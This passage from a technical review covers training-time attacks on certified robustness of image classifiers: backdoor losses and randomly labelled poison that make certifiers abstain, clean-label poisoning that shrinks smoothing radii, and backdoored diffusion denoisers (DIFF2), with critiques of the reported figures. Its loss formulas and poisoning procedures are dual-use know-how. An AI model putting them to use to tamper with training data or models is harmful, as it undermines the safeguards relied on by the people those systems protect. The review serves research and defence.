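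The three goals don't specify whether the label on a triggered input should be correct, and Lorenz and colleagues allow it to be wrong in most of their experiments. They argue that this is only a small disadvantage to the attacker, because customers don't know the trigger and can't test for it. If a customer obtained triggered samples, they would presumably run the certifier on them too and notice the failures. This reasoning applies to tests before deployment. After deployment, a person who reviews cases where the system abstained may also see the wrong labels and become suspicious.

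### The direct attack

An attacker with direct access can write all three goals into the training loss:

α · L_nat(f(x), y) + β · L_rob(f(x), y) + γ · L_bckd(f(t(x)), y).

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the clean image. The second is the CROWN-IBP loss on the same image. Both are standard. The third term is new, and training computes it on the triggered image:

L_bckd = max(0, min over i ≠ y of [lower bound of logit y − upper bound of logit i]).

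For each wrong class i, the expression in brackets is the lead that the certifier can guarantee for the correct class y. The certifier can certify y only if every lead is positive, so the smallest lead determines whether it succeeds. While the smallest lead is positive, the loss equals that lead, and each training step reduces it by lowering the bound of the correct class or raising the upper bound of the closest wrong class. When the lead reaches zero, y can no longer be certified and the loss stops driving changes to the bounds. Without the floor at zero, the optimiser could keep reducing the loss indefinitely by making the lead more negative, and training would diverge.

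In the two-neuron network from the first section, at ε = 0.1, the linear certifier computes that logit A is at least 0.5, while logit B is 0.4. The guaranteed lead is 0.1, so L_bckd is 0.1. If training raises B to 0.5, the loss becomes zero and the certifier can no longer certify the input. At the input itself, A still leads by 0.7 to 0.5, so the label is unchanged.

Lorenz and colleagues compute the third term with a smaller perturbation set, of radius ε/2, because they found that this made the attack generalise better. In the example, x1 ranges only down to 0.55 and A is at least 0.6, so training must raise B to 0.6 before the loss is zero. When the customer runs the certifier at the full radius, the lower bound of A is 0.5, which is 0.1 below B. This margin helps with test images on which the backdoor works slightly less well than in training.

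Choosing the three weights is fairly easy. γ can be large because the third term quickly reaches zero and then has no further influence. The balance between α and β sets the usual tradeoff between accuracy and certified robustness, and the attacker can choose it by following published advice on CROWN-IBP.

However, the formula uses the true class y, whereas the certifier checks whichever label the network predicts. If the network labels a triggered 3 as an 8 with a wide margin, the guaranteed lead of the correct class is negative, so L_bckd is zero, but the certifier still issues a certificate for "8". Training does nothing to remove such certificates. This may be one reason the direct attack left 10.5 to 61.5 per cent of triggered MNIST images certified, depending on ε. Lorenz and colleagues do not report how many of those certificates were for wrong labels.

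An attacker who wants correct labels on triggered images can add a fourth term, L_nat(f(t(x)), y), the ordinary loss on the triggered image. This term also helps block certification, because the certifier cannot certify a prediction of y when the guaranteed lead of y is zero or less.

### The indirect attack

With indirect access, the attacker cannot change the loss, so they have to get a similar result by changing the training data. They take some clean images, add the trigger to each, give each a label chosen uniformly at random from all the classes, and add the results to the training set. In their main experiments, Lorenz and colleagues used a poison ratio of 1 per cent (the number of poisoned images divided by the number of clean ones). For MNIST this means 600 poisoned images, about 60 of which will have the right label by chance.

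The effect of random labels follows from the cross-entropy loss. Suppose the network assigns probabilities p₁ to p₁₀ to the ten digits on a triggered image. If each label is equally likely, the expected loss is

−(1/10) · (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p₁₀).

The expected loss is smallest when all ten probabilities are equal, where it is ln 10, or about 2.30. A network that gave one digit a probability of 0.9 and divided the rest equally would have an expected loss of about 4.06. Training therefore penalises confidence in any class on triggered images. Equal probabilities mean equal logits, so no class has a margin over the others, and a small change within the perturbation set or a little slack in the bounds is enough to make certification fail.

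A network can also memorise the labels of individual poisoned images instead of learning to make low-confidence predictions. That would not help certification much either, because similar-looking images would have different labels, with class boundaries between them.

As with an ordinary backdoor, clean images are largely unaffected because they lack the white square.

The MNIST results suggest that the poison reduces the margin without eliminating it. With natural training, which includes no robustness measures, the poisoned networks labelled 29.3 per cent of triggered digits correctly. Guessing would give about 10 per cent, so the shape of the digit still has some influence. The certificates also disappear gradually as ε grows. The certifier succeeded on 53.6 per cent of triggered images at ε = 0.01 (96.9 per cent without the attack), 15.6 per cent at 0.02 (88.3 per cent), 1.4 per cent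 at 0.03 (58.3 per cent) and none at 0.04 (20.6 per cent).

Certified training changes this pattern. Poisoned MNIST networks trained with CROWN-IBP kept certificates on 33.8 per cent of triggered images at ε = 0.02, but on 84.7 per cent at 0.04 and 93.6 per cent at 0.05. Lorenz and colleagues conjecture that a loss based on worst-case bounds pushes the network to predict some label robustly, even when the training labels carry no information. Such a loss favours narrow bounds, and when they are narrow enough, a label needs only a tiny lead over the others to be certified. Most of the predicted labels were wrong (covered in a later section).

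### The experiments

The MNIST images are greyscale and measure 28 × 28 pixels, and the networks for them have four fully connected layers. The other data set, the German traffic sign recognition benchmark (GTSRB), contains colour photographs of 43 kinds of sign. For GTSRB, Lorenz and colleagues used a network with two convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. The trigger for both data sets was the white corner square from BadNets, an early backdoor attack.

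Lorenz and colleagues tested the indirect attack against victims who used natural training, adversarial training with PGD, or certified training with CROWN-IBP. The adversarial training gave equal weight to each original image and its attacked version. For MNIST, they trained a separate network for each of five values of ε. The certifier was auto_LiRPA, a program that computes CROWN's linear bounds. They used its most precise mode, which traces the bounds from the outputs all the way back to the inputs.

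The table gives certified robustness in per cent. The baseline for the direct attack is a network with certified training and no backdoor. For the larger network, the clean figures probably come from the poisoned network, but the study's wording leaves some doubt.

| Data and attack | Training | ε | Clean, no attack | Clean, attacked | Triggered, no attack | Triggered, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
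| MNIST, indirect | Natural | 0.02 | 87.5 | 86.6 | 88.3 | 15.6 |
| MNIST, indirect | Adversarial | 0.02 | 92.1 | 91.5 | 92.3 | 15.7 |
| MNIST, indirect | Certified | 0.02 | 97.3 | 97.2 | 97.2 | 33.8 |
| MNIST, direct | Three losses | 0.02 | 97.3 | 97.1 | 97.2 | 14.6 |
| MNIST, direct, correct labels | Four losses | 0.05 | 94.8 | 94.1 | 94.8 | 0.0 |
| GTSRB, indirect | Natural | 0.005 | 46.7 | 38.4 | 47.3 | 13.1 |
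| GTSRB, indirect | Adversarial | 0.005 | 62.5 | 56.4 | 63.1 | 17.5 |
| GTSRB, indirect | Certified | 0.005 | 83.2 | 82.2 | 83.0 | 40.8 |
| GTSRB, larger network, indirect | Adversarial | 0.003 | – | 50 | – | 32 |
| GTSRB, larger network, indirect | Adversarial | 0.005 | – | 20 | – | 10 |

The attack left accuracy on clean images within about one percentage point of the baseline everywhere.

Clean certified robustness was not always preserved as well. On GTSRB with natural training, it fell from 46.7 to 38.4 per cent at ε = 0.005 and from 18.7 to 11.0 per cent at ε = 0.01. Lorenz and colleagues describe such changes as slight. A customer who trains once on poisoned data would not notice the drop, having no clean network to compare against, but a team that regularly retrains on fresh data might well investigate a drop of eight points. With certified training the drop was only one point, so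 the attack is hardest to notice for the customers most likely to run a certifier.

The tested values of ε are small. On MNIST, ε = 0.02 allows each pixel to change by about five brightness levels out of 255. The usual benchmarks for certified training on MNIST use 0.1 and 0.3, but Lorenz and colleagues tested only up to 0.05. At that radius, the indirect attack barely reduced the number of certificates for networks with certified training. If the trend continues, adding randomly labelled images would cause few extra abstentions at the benchmark radii, at least on MNIST. The traffic signs may behave differently, because at ε = 0.01 the attack reduced the certified share from 73.4 to 32.2 per cent even with certified training. No experiment covers larger radii on the traffic-sign data set.

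### How much damage 1 per cent of poisoned data does

The tables in the later version do not support the first abstract's claim that adding 1 per cent of poisoned data lowers certified robustness by up to 95 percentage points. A drop of 95 points occurs only in the direct attack with correct labels, where the attacker controls the whole training procedure and certified robustness falls from 94.8 per cent to zero at ε = 0.05. For the indirect attack, the largest drop in the main MNIST table is about 77 points, from 92.3 to 15.7 per cent with adversarial training at ε = 0.02.

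Lorenz and colleagues dropped this claim from the final abstract, which instead gives the figure quoted earlier, up to 100 per cent abstention. The tables include that result: with natural or adversarial training, the certifier failed to certify any triggered image at ε = 0.04 and 0.05. But in these settings it already failed on between 66 and 96 per cent of triggered images without any attack, and on about as many clean ones. Hardly anyone would deploy a system that abstains on two thirds or more of its ordinary inputs.

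The results at ε = 0.02 are more informative because the networks were still usable there. Poisoning raised the abstention rate on triggered images from 11.7 to 84.4 per cent with natural training, and from 2.8 to 66.2 per cent with certified training.

A further experiment varied the poison ratio for natural training at ε = 0.02. Certified robustness on triggered images was 8.9 per cent with 0.5 per cent of poison, as mentioned earlier, and 3.5 per cent with 1 per cent of poison. Adding more made little further difference. However, the main table gives 15.6 per cent for what should be the same experiment at 1 per cent. Sampling error is less than half a point on each figure, so it cannot explain a gap of 12 points, and the trained networks must have differed. The most likely explanation is variation between runs, since the initial weights and the poison labels are both random.

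The tables do not measure this variation, so small differences between settings mean little. A poison ratio of 0.5 per cent in one experiment did more damage than 1 per cent in the other, so the figures cannot show how damage grows with the ratio. Both amounts were enough to cut the certified share from 88.3 per cent to below 16 per cent every time.

The paper also has smaller inconsistencies. The text gives the largest drop from the indirect attack as 85 points, which matches the poison-ratio experiment but not the main table. It also refers to 70 networks, but seven training settings at five values of ε make 35. Perhaps each network was run twice, or counted once for clean images and once for triggered ones. For the direct attack, the table gives a 48-point loss in accuracy on triggered images, but the accuracies it lists, 98.8 and 46.9 per cent, differ by 52 points. These discrepancies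 do not change the overall findings, since the effects are far larger.

### Is this only an untargeted backdoor?

In most of the experiments, the trigger also makes the network much less accurate. Accuracy on triggered MNIST images fell from 98.2 to 29.3 per cent under the indirect attack with natural training, and to 46.9 per cent under the three-loss direct attack. On traffic signs it fell to about 30 per cent for all three training methods. One could therefore argue that Lorenz and colleagues built an untargeted backdoor, which makes the network give wrong labels of no particular class, and that the certifier merely reacted to it. On this view, the certifier is working as intended when it abstains, because the system would otherwise have accepted wrong labels for around 70 per cent of the triggered images.

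This is largely right for the indirect attack. An attacker who adds randomly labelled images damages the network whether or not anyone runs a certifier, so the certifier did not create the weakness. A certifier that forces abstention on most of the damaged cases reduces the harm, although the fallback then has to handle many cases the network would have got wrong, and some correct predictions are withheld.

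The direct attack with four losses is harder to dismiss. The network labelled 98.6 per cent of triggered images correctly, compared with 98.7 per cent of clean ones. But certified robustness fell from 98.1 per cent on clean images to 95.7 per cent on triggered ones at ε = 0.01, from 95.7 to 7.8 per cent at ε = 0.03, and from 94.1 to 0.0 per cent at ε = 0.05. In a system that used this network without a certifier, adding the white square would have almost no visible effect. Relying on an online certifier at ε = 0.05 would let an attacker use the same square to make the system abstain every time, even though the label it withheld would nearly always have been right.

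Requiring correct labels made the attack much weaker at ε = 0.01, where the three-loss version had left only 61.5 per cent of triggered images certified. The fourth loss term gives the correct class a clear lead at the image itself, and that lead is unlikely to disappear within a small perturbation set. But at ε = 0.05, adding the fourth term cut the share of certified images from 20.5 per cent to zero. This is consistent with the gap in the backdoor loss described above, because a network that gives correct labels cannot satisfy the loss by being confidently wrong.

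The evidence for this answer to the sceptic is narrow. Lorenz and colleagues tested the four-loss version only on MNIST, at three radii, and for an attacker with full control over training. They do not report a way to produce the same behaviour by adding data. They also did not try either version of the direct attack on traffic signs, although their example of the car manufacturer's supplier depends on such an attack.

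The danger in offline use is also uncertain. If the customer certifies only before deployment, the four-loss network still labels a triggered image correctly, and the attacker needs a second perturbation, within ε, to change that label. A missing certificate does not prove that such a perturbation exists. Running an attack such as PGD on the triggered images would test for one, but Lorenz and colleagues do not report doing this.

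The earlier example, in which a change within ε makes an input lose its certificate, needed no backdoor, and *Degradation Attacks on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks* reports experiments with such changes. Nobody appears to have compared the two methods directly, so it is unknown how many more abstentions the backdoor would cause on the same network.

### Other certifiers and larger networks

Lorenz and colleagues repeated the MNIST certification at ε = 0.02 with DeepPoly to test whether the backdoor depended on the choice of certifier. DeepPoly certified 15.9 per cent of triggered images for the network with natural training, 15.8 per cent with adversarial training and 33.8 per cent with certified training. The figures with auto_LiRPA were 15.6, 15.7 and 33.8 per cent. They take the similar results as evidence that the attack works against certifiers in general.

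Both programs use the same kind of linear bounds, so their near agreement is unsurprising. A complete verifier would have been a better test, because it would have shown how many of the triggered predictions were truly non-robust and how many were robust but had linear bounds too loose to certify them. A customer could recover the robust cases with a slower, more precise certifier, but no sound certifier can certify the non-robust ones. Random labels encourage equal logits, which suggests that the predictions are truly non-robust, but the experiments do not establish this.

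Interval and Lipschitz-based certifiers would also make useful comparisons. Lipschitz-based certifiers might be easier to defeat by reducing the gap between the logits, because the bound K on how quickly that gap can change is the same for every input. Without experiments, this is a guess.

The larger network had six convolutional layers in three blocks. Lorenz and colleagues trained it on GTSRB with adversarial training at ε = 0.01, once on clean and once on poisoned data. At that radius the certifier failed on every image for both networks, so the test could not show whether the backdoor had any effect. They therefore reduced ε. At 0.005 the certified share was 20 per cent on clean images and 10 per cent on triggered ones, and at 0.003 it was 50 and 32 per cent.

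They conclude that the attack still works on larger networks and that model size does not inherently limit it, because adding data does not depend on the architecture. The result is much weaker than this suggests. The larger network lost half of its certificates or less. With the same kind of training and the same radius of 0.005, the smaller traffic sign network lost more than two thirds, as its certification rate fell from 56.4 per cent on clean images to 17.5 per cent on triggered ones. Even without the trigger, the larger network would have abstained on 80 per cent of images at 0.005.

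The radius of 0.003 has little practical meaning, because neighbouring brightness levels in an 8-bit image are 1/255 apart, or about 0.0039. If the attacker submits an ordinary image file and the system does not resize it, changing even one pixel by a single level takes the image outside the perturbation set. A certificate at this radius therefore rules out no attack of that kind, and losing it does not make the customer any less protected against such attacks.

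The experiments also differ from the scenarios that motivate them. The white square always occupied the same corner of a digital image, whereas a sticker on a real traffic sign would appear at varying positions, sizes and angles, and in changing light. Other researchers have made physical triggers work for ordinary backdoors, so this may be solvable, but nobody has shown that such a trigger can reliably remove certificates. The malware scanner scenario has even less support, because the study didn't test malware and its perturbation set, small changes to every pixel, has no obvious counterpart in program code.

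As of October 2026, nobody appears to have independently repeated these experiments, or tested the same attacks on α,β-CROWN or on networks trained with MTL-IBP or SABR. The training method could matter a great deal. At ε = 0.04 on MNIST, the indirect attack removed every certificate on triggered images from the adversarially trained network, but left 84.7 per cent on the one trained with CROWN-IBP. Current methods mix adversarial and interval losses, so their results might fall anywhere between the two. The attacks are also untested on CIFAR-10, the data set researchers most often use to compare certified training methods.

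The same three researchers have since turned to defence. *FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) and *MIBP-Cert* (2025) extend certification to the training process, so that a guarantee can also cover changes to the training data. Neither paper repeats the backdoor experiments on newer certifiers or larger networks.

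## Training-time attacks on randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing uses only the labels that a network predicts for noisy copies of an input, so an attacker gains nothing by loosening the bounds inside the network. The attacker has to change those labels, and researchers have found two ways to do this through training. In *How Robust Are Randomized Smoothing Based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2021) alter the training images of one class so that the trained network gives the whole class small certified radii, without any trigger. In *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2024) plant a backdoor in the denoiser, a network that some smoothing systems place in front of the classifier to remove the added noise.

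### How a closer vote shrinks the radius

With only two classes, pB equals 1 − pA and the certified radius is R = σ · Φ⁻¹(pA). If σ is 0.25 and 98 per cent of the noisy copies of a picture get the label "ship", the radius is about 0.51. If only 60 per cent do, it is about 0.06. The smoothed classifier outputs "ship" in both cases, so its accuracy does not change.

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, three colour values for each of 32 × 32 pixels. A radius of 0.51 covers a change of two brightness levels (out of 255) in every number. A radius of 0.06 covers a change of one level in only about 260 of them. A system that requires protection up to a distance of 0.25 would accept the prediction with the larger radius and abstain on the one with the smaller radius.

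### Poisoning a whole class

Mehra and colleagues pick a target class and try to lower its average certified radius on ordinary test images. The attacker can change training images but not the training procedure, so they have to judge each set of poisoned images by the network that training would produce from it. This gives an optimisation problem with two levels:

min over u₁, …, uₘ of R̄(θ*), where θ* minimises L(clean data and poisoned data; θ).

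Each uᵢ is the altered version of a training image xᵢ, L is the developer's training loss, and R̄ is the target class's average certified radius. At the inner level, the developer trains on the data to get weights θ*. At the outer level, the attacker looks for the altered images whose resulting weights give the smallest R̄.

In practice, an attacker alternates between the levels. They train a network on the current images, estimate how a small change to each image would alter the trained weights and so the radius, and then change the images to lower the radius. The estimate is difficult because the share of votes is a count, which does not respond to tiny changes in the weights. The attacker therefore needs a smooth substitute, such as the average predicted probability over the noisy copies. Calculating exactly how the trained weights depend on a training image also requires second derivatives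 of the loss with respect to all the weights, so for a deep network the attacker can only approximate it.

The attack is clean-label. Each uᵢ keeps the correct label and must stay so close to xᵢ that a person cannot see the difference. This makes the poison much harder to spot than the randomly labelled images in the previous section.

Mehra and colleagues also analyse a linear classifier in one dimension, where shifting one class's training points moves the boundary between the classes. Here the certified radius R is the distance to the boundary. If a point x lies to the right of a boundary t, a noisy copy of x also lands to the right with probability Φ((x − t)/σ), and putting this into the radius formula gives R = x − t.

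Suppose the points of class A lie close to 0.5, those of class B lie close to −0.5, and training places the boundary halfway between the two averages, at 0. The average radius of class A is then 0.5. The attacker moves A's training points 0.2 to the right, away from B, so their average becomes 0.7 and the boundary moves to 0.1. The test points of class A are still near 0.5, so their average radius falls to 0.4, while B's rises to 0.6. The predicted labels of the test points stay the same. The poisoned points also look like especially clear examples of class A, since they lie farther from B than the originals did.

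A shift too faint to see can be large compared with a certified radius. Changing every pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a shift with an ℓ2 length of about 1.7, more than three times the radius of 0.51 in the earlier example. Noise with σ = 0.25 is far longer, but it points in a different direction in each copy and largely averages out during training, whereas a shift shared by many ship images does not.

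### What the poisoning did to ships

Mehra and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10 against three ways of training a network for smoothing. Gaussian augmentation adds random noise to the training images so the network learns to label noisy inputs. MACER adds a loss term that directly rewards larger certified radii. SmoothAdv applies adversarial training to the smoothed classifier. The table gives the results for the CIFAR-10 class "Ship" at σ = 0.25. The last column shows the share of votes that would produce each average radius if there were only two classes.

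| Training method | Average radius, clean data | Average radius, poisoned data | Reduction | Equivalent share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation | 0.521 | 0.059 | 89% | 98% → 59% |
| MACER | 0.593 | 0.379 | 36% | 99% → 94% |
| SmoothAdv | 0.504 | 0.271 | 46% | 98% → 86% |

At this σ and 99.9 per cent confidence, even a unanimous vote among 100,000 noisy copies gives a radius of only about 0.95.

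Gaussian augmentation, the simplest of the three methods, lost almost all of its certified radius. MACER and SmoothAdv kept more of theirs, much as Lorenz and colleagues found that certified training on MNIST preserved more certificates than ordinary training did. This does not prove that MACER and SmoothAdv are safer. Their training losses are more complicated, which makes the inner level of the attacker's optimisation problem harder to solve. The attacker may therefore have found poison that was further from the worst possible, and a better solver might do more damage.

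A developer also cannot tell from an average radius how often the system will abstain. By the usual convention, a misclassified image counts as having a radius of zero, so the average can fall because radii shrink, because errors increase, or both. An average of 0.059 could mean that nearly every ship has a radius of about 0.06, or that one ship in ten has a radius of 0.59 and the others have none. A system that requires a radius of 0.25 would abstain on every ship in the first case but accept one in ten in the second. With MACER's poisoned average of 0.379, the same system might still accept most ships.

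The attacker does not need to know exactly how the developer will train the network. Mehra and colleagues found that images poisoned against one training method also reduced the certified radius under other methods and network architectures. This makes the attack more practical, because someone who tampers with a public data set usually cannot know who will use it or how.

The attack, however, requires a lot of access to the data. Mehra and colleagues altered every training image in the target class. In CIFAR-10, ships account for 5,000 of the 50,000 training images, so an attacker targeting them would change 10 per cent of the data, compared with the 1 per cent that Lorenz and colleagues added. The attacker must also edit existing images rather than contribute new ones. A company that supplies all the ship images or someone who controls the server hosting the data set could do this, but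 an ordinary contributor could not. In a separate test, Mehra and colleagues altered only 1 per cent of the data, but they targeted single test images. There is therefore no evidence that a small amount of such poison can shrink the radius of an entire class.

They did not test the attack on ImageNet. This gap is important because one of the main reasons to choose smoothing is that it works on images of that size. Each ImageNet class is a much smaller share of the data, about 1,300 images out of 1.28 million, or 0.1 per cent, but the attacker would have to train a much larger network repeatedly to compute the poison. Nobody knows whether the attack would still work with the computing power available to an attacker.

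Later papers cite the attack but do not seem to have developed it. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) lists it among related work and develops a theory of how smoothed voting classifiers can generalise well and have larger certified radii. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) smooths the training data as a defence, an approach a later section covers.

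### Why smoothing systems use a denoiser

An ordinary classifier does badly on images with heavy noise, so its vote is close and its certified radii are small. One solution is to train the classifier on noisy images. Another, called denoised smoothing, leaves the classifier as it is and denoises each noisy copy first. Diffusion models are well suited to this because they are generative networks that learn to turn random noise into an image by removing a little noise at a time, which makes any diffusion model a denoiser.

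*Beyond Classification* (2025) describes the procedure for each noisy copy:

1. Add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the input.
2. Find the step of the diffusion process that has the same proportion of noise, using σ² = (1 − ᾱ)/ᾱ, and multiply the noisy image by √ᾱ so that it has the scale the model expects. For σ = 0.5, ᾱ is 0.8 and the factor is about 0.89.
3. Let the diffusion model remove the noise.
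4. Let the classifier label the result.

The system then counts the labels and computes the radius as usual. The smoothing theorem applies to the denoiser and classifier as a single function, whatever that function computes. Developers can therefore combine ready-made parts and still get valid certificates, but a valid certificate is no evidence that the denoiser is free of tampering.

Few developers train their own diffusion model, because training takes so long. Li, Pang and colleagues cite a training run on pictures of bedrooms that took more than two weeks on eight Nvidia V100 processors. Developers therefore download models from platforms such as Hugging Face, where researchers had found more than 100 malicious models, according to a 2024 news report cited in the same paper.

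Adding a third-party denoiser improves protection against small perturbations, but it also gives the supplier control over what the classifier receives. A developer could train the classifier on carefully checked data and keep its weights secret, and every input would still pass through the denoiser first. One altered denoiser can also affect many systems, because developers can combine it with different classifiers.

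### How DIFF2 plants the backdoor

Li, Pang and colleagues call their attack DIFF2. The attacker does not know the developer's classifier, so they use a substitute to prepare the attack. In most experiments, the substitute was a ResNet-18 and the developer's classifier was a ResNet-50, a deeper image classifier from the same family.

The attacker first looks for a trigger r that makes the substitute misclassify as many images as possible. The triggered version of an image x is

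t(x) = (1 − α)x + αr,

where α sets the strength of the trigger, 0.05 by default. This trigger is a faint pattern over the whole picture, unlike the white corner square of the previous section. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, it changes each of them by at most 0.05, or about 13 brightness levels.

A normal denoiser removes much of such a pattern along with the noise. The attacker therefore takes a normal diffusion model and trains it further on both clean and triggered images. The loss for each pair is

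‖e − ê(clean image with noise e)‖² + λ‖e* − ê(triggered image with noise e*)‖²,

where ê is the model's estimate of the noise in the image. To keep the first term small, the model has to go on restoring clean images. The second term teaches it that the trigger is part of the picture and not part of the noise, so it restores the trigger as well. The classifier then receives the harmful pattern intact.

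DIFF2 thus disables the defence for one particular pattern. The clearest evidence comes from tests of purification, a related defence that uses a diffusion model to clean an input once before classification and computes no certificate. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-50 mislabelled 82.1 per cent of triggered images without a diffusion model, 11.6 per cent with a normal one, which is close to its usual error rate, and 81.7 per cent with the altered one. Accuracy on clean images was 89.2 per cent with the normal model and 89.0 per cent with the altered one.

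Li, Pang and colleagues also tried a small patch in the corner as the trigger. The patch does not fool the classifier by itself, so the denoiser has to learn to turn a patched image into an adversarial one. The patch caused an error rate of 87.3 per cent in the same purification test. However, accuracy on clean images fell to 80.6 per cent and training often collapsed, so a developer would be more likely to notice the damage.

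### The effect of DIFF2 on certificates

Li, Pang and colleagues certified 500 random test images, using 10,000 noisy copies of each and σ = 0.5. The table gives certified accuracy, the share of images classified correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the one shown.

| Data set | Radius | Clean, normal denoiser | Clean, altered denoiser | Triggered, normal denoiser | Triggered, altered denoiser |
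|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 61.4% | 59.8% | 59.8% | 8.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 48.3% | 44.2% | 46.7% | 17.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.5 | 28.8% | 25.6% | 27.4% | 2.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.0 | 17.3% | 15.4% | 16.6% | 4.7% |

With the normal denoiser, the trigger made almost no difference. With the altered one, certified accuracy on triggered CIFAR-10 images fell by 51 percentage points at a radius of 0.5 and by 29 points at 1.0. The 95 per cent sampling margin for 500 images is about four points, so both drops are too large to be due to chance.

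However, one smoothed classifier at one noise level cannot produce these figures. An image with a certified radius of at least 1.0 also has one of at least 0.5, so certified accuracy cannot rise as the required radius grows. Yet it rises from 8.7 to 17.4 per cent for triggered CIFAR-10 images, and from 2.4 to 4.7 per cent on CIFAR-100. Li, Pang and colleagues suggest that larger perturbations disrupt the trigger, but certifying a larger radius does not involve adding a larger perturbation. The procedure uses the same noisy copies and compares the resulting radius with a higher threshold.

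A more likely explanation is that the two rows come from different noise levels. With more noise, even the altered denoiser would have more trouble restoring the trigger, which would weaken the effect. A misprint is less likely because the same pattern occurs on both data sets. The drop at 0.5 is good evidence that the attack works, but the comparison between the two radii is unreliable until someone repeats the test.

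The paper also gives the significance level as 0.5, whereas 0.001 is usual. If that is correct, the procedure used almost no safety margin when estimating the vote. The effect on the results would be small, because 10,000 copies are enough to estimate the vote quite precisely. With two classes, if the winning class received 90 per cent of the votes, the radius would be about 0.64 instead of 0.62.

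Certified accuracy combines two kinds of failure that have very different consequences. If the vote among a triggered image's noisy copies is too close, an online system abstains. If most of the copies get the same wrong label, the system can issue a valid certificate for a wrong answer. Li, Pang and colleagues do not report the two separately. DIFF2 optimises its trigger to cause misclassification rather than a close vote, so we cannot tell from the 8.7 per cent figure how often an attacker would force the system to abstain and use its fallback.

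Smoothing limits what any trigger can achieve, even when the attacker built the denoiser. Moving an input by a distance d reduces its true radius (computed from the exact vote shares) by at most d. With the altered denoiser, 44.2 per cent of clean CIFAR-10 images had correct certificates at a radius of 1.0. A trigger no longer than 0.5 would have left all of them with a radius of at least 0.5. Only 8.7 per cent of triggered images had a radius that large, so, if these figures are right, the trigger must be longer than 0.5 for at least a third of the images. This is plausible, since a pattern that changes every pixel value by up to 0.05 can have a length of up to 2.8. Removing larger radii therefore takes a larger trigger, which may be easier to see.

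Most of the other tests of DIFF2 concern purification, and their results may not apply to certification. In one test, the attacker poisoned the data that the developer used to adapt a normal diffusion model, rather than supplying the model. The error rate on triggered images was 41.5 per cent when 0.3 per cent of this data was poisoned, 74.9 per cent at 1 per cent, and 79.1 per cent at 2 per cent. The attack also caused a ResNet-50 to make errors on 74.2 per cent of triggered ImageNet images at 256 × 256 pixels. On CIFAR-10, the error rate was 78.6 per cent when the developer's classifier was a ResNet-50, but 35.4 per cent when it was a vision transformer, a very different architecture from the attacker's substitute. Adding a transformer to the set of substitutes raised the vision transformer's error rate to 57.3 per cent. If certification behaves in the same way, a developer gains some protection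 from using an architecture that the attacker did not expect.

The final version appeared at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025 as *Watch the Watchers! On the Security Risks of Robustness-Enhancing Diffusion Models*, with the same certification results. Later research on backdoors in diffusion models has mostly examined other targets. *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (2025) warns that an altered model could compromise a whole certification system, but mainly studies attacks that make a model generate forbidden or copyrighted images. *BadRSSD Backdoor Attacks on Regularized Self Supervised Diffusion Models* (2026) attacks the internal representations that a model uses for generation. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the certification test independently. Developers still have reason to download diffusion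 models, because researchers continue to build defences on them, such as the new purification method *NADD* (2026).

### What tests on clean data can reveal

A developer can detect the poisoning of a class by measuring the average certified radius of each class on clean test images. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images of ships, enough to show that a fall from 0.521 to 0.059 is not due to chance. The average over all classes is much less informative. If all ten classes started at 0.521 and only the ships fell to 0.059, the average would fall by 9 per cent, to 0.475. With MACER's figures, the same calculation gives a fall of less than 4 per cent, which a developer could easily mistake for ordinary variation between training runs.

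Even the results for each class need a baseline, such as results from an earlier network trained on trusted images. Some classes are naturally harder than others, so a low radius for ships does not prove that anyone has tampered with the data. Without a baseline, the fall from 0.593 to 0.379 under MACER could be mistaken for a sign that ships are a difficult class.

The test images must also come from a different source than the training images. In the one-dimensional example, ordinary test points of class A had an average radius of 0.4 after the attack, down from 0.5. But the poisoned points lie near 0.7, which is 0.6 from the new boundary, so a developer who had set some of them aside for testing would conclude that the class had become more robust.

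Clean tests do not help in this way against DIFF2. The altered denoiser lowered certified accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 61.4 to 59.8 per cent at a radius of 0.5, which is within the sampling margin. Splitting the result by class would not reveal the attack either, because no clean test image contains the trigger. At a radius of 1.0, the drop was about four points. A test with all 10,000 images could confirm a drop of that size, but only if the developer had the unaltered denoiser for comparison, in which case they would have no reason to use the altered one.

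The two attacks would also look different to the operator of a deployed system. A system trained on poisoned images of ships would abstain on too many ordinary ones from its first day, even if the attacker did nothing further, and user complaints might lead the operator to inspect the training data. A system with an altered denoiser would behave normally until someone submitted an image containing the trigger.

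## Valid-looking certificates for wrong answers

A triggered image does not always lose its certificate. It may keep one although the network gives it the wrong label, or although the deployed system computes something different from the network that the certifier analysed. Let f be the network as a mathematical function, y the true label of x, and r the program that runs on the deployed machine. A user would like the prediction on x to be

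- stable: f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in the perturbation set S(x)
- correct: f(x) = y
- faithfully deployed: r(x′) gives the same label as f(x′) for every x′ in S(x).

A sound certifier proves only that the prediction is stable. It has no access to y, and most certifiers do not analyse r.

### Stable but wrong

Some certified predictions are wrong even without an attack. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) certified 46.12 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.141, but only 35.95 per cent were both certified and correct, so about 22 per cent of the certificates were for wrong labels. On MNIST, which is much easier, the share was 0.4 per cent.

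Poisoned training data can greatly increase the share of certificates issued for wrong answers. When Lorenz and colleagues added randomly labelled images to MNIST and used certified training at ε = 0.05, 93.6 per cent of triggered images received certificates, but mean accuracy on triggered images was only 8.8 per cent. At most 8.8 per cent of these images could therefore be both certified and correctly labelled. The remaining certificates, covering at least 84.8 per cent of triggered images (93.6 − 8.8), were for the wrong digit and made up at least nine in ten of those issued.

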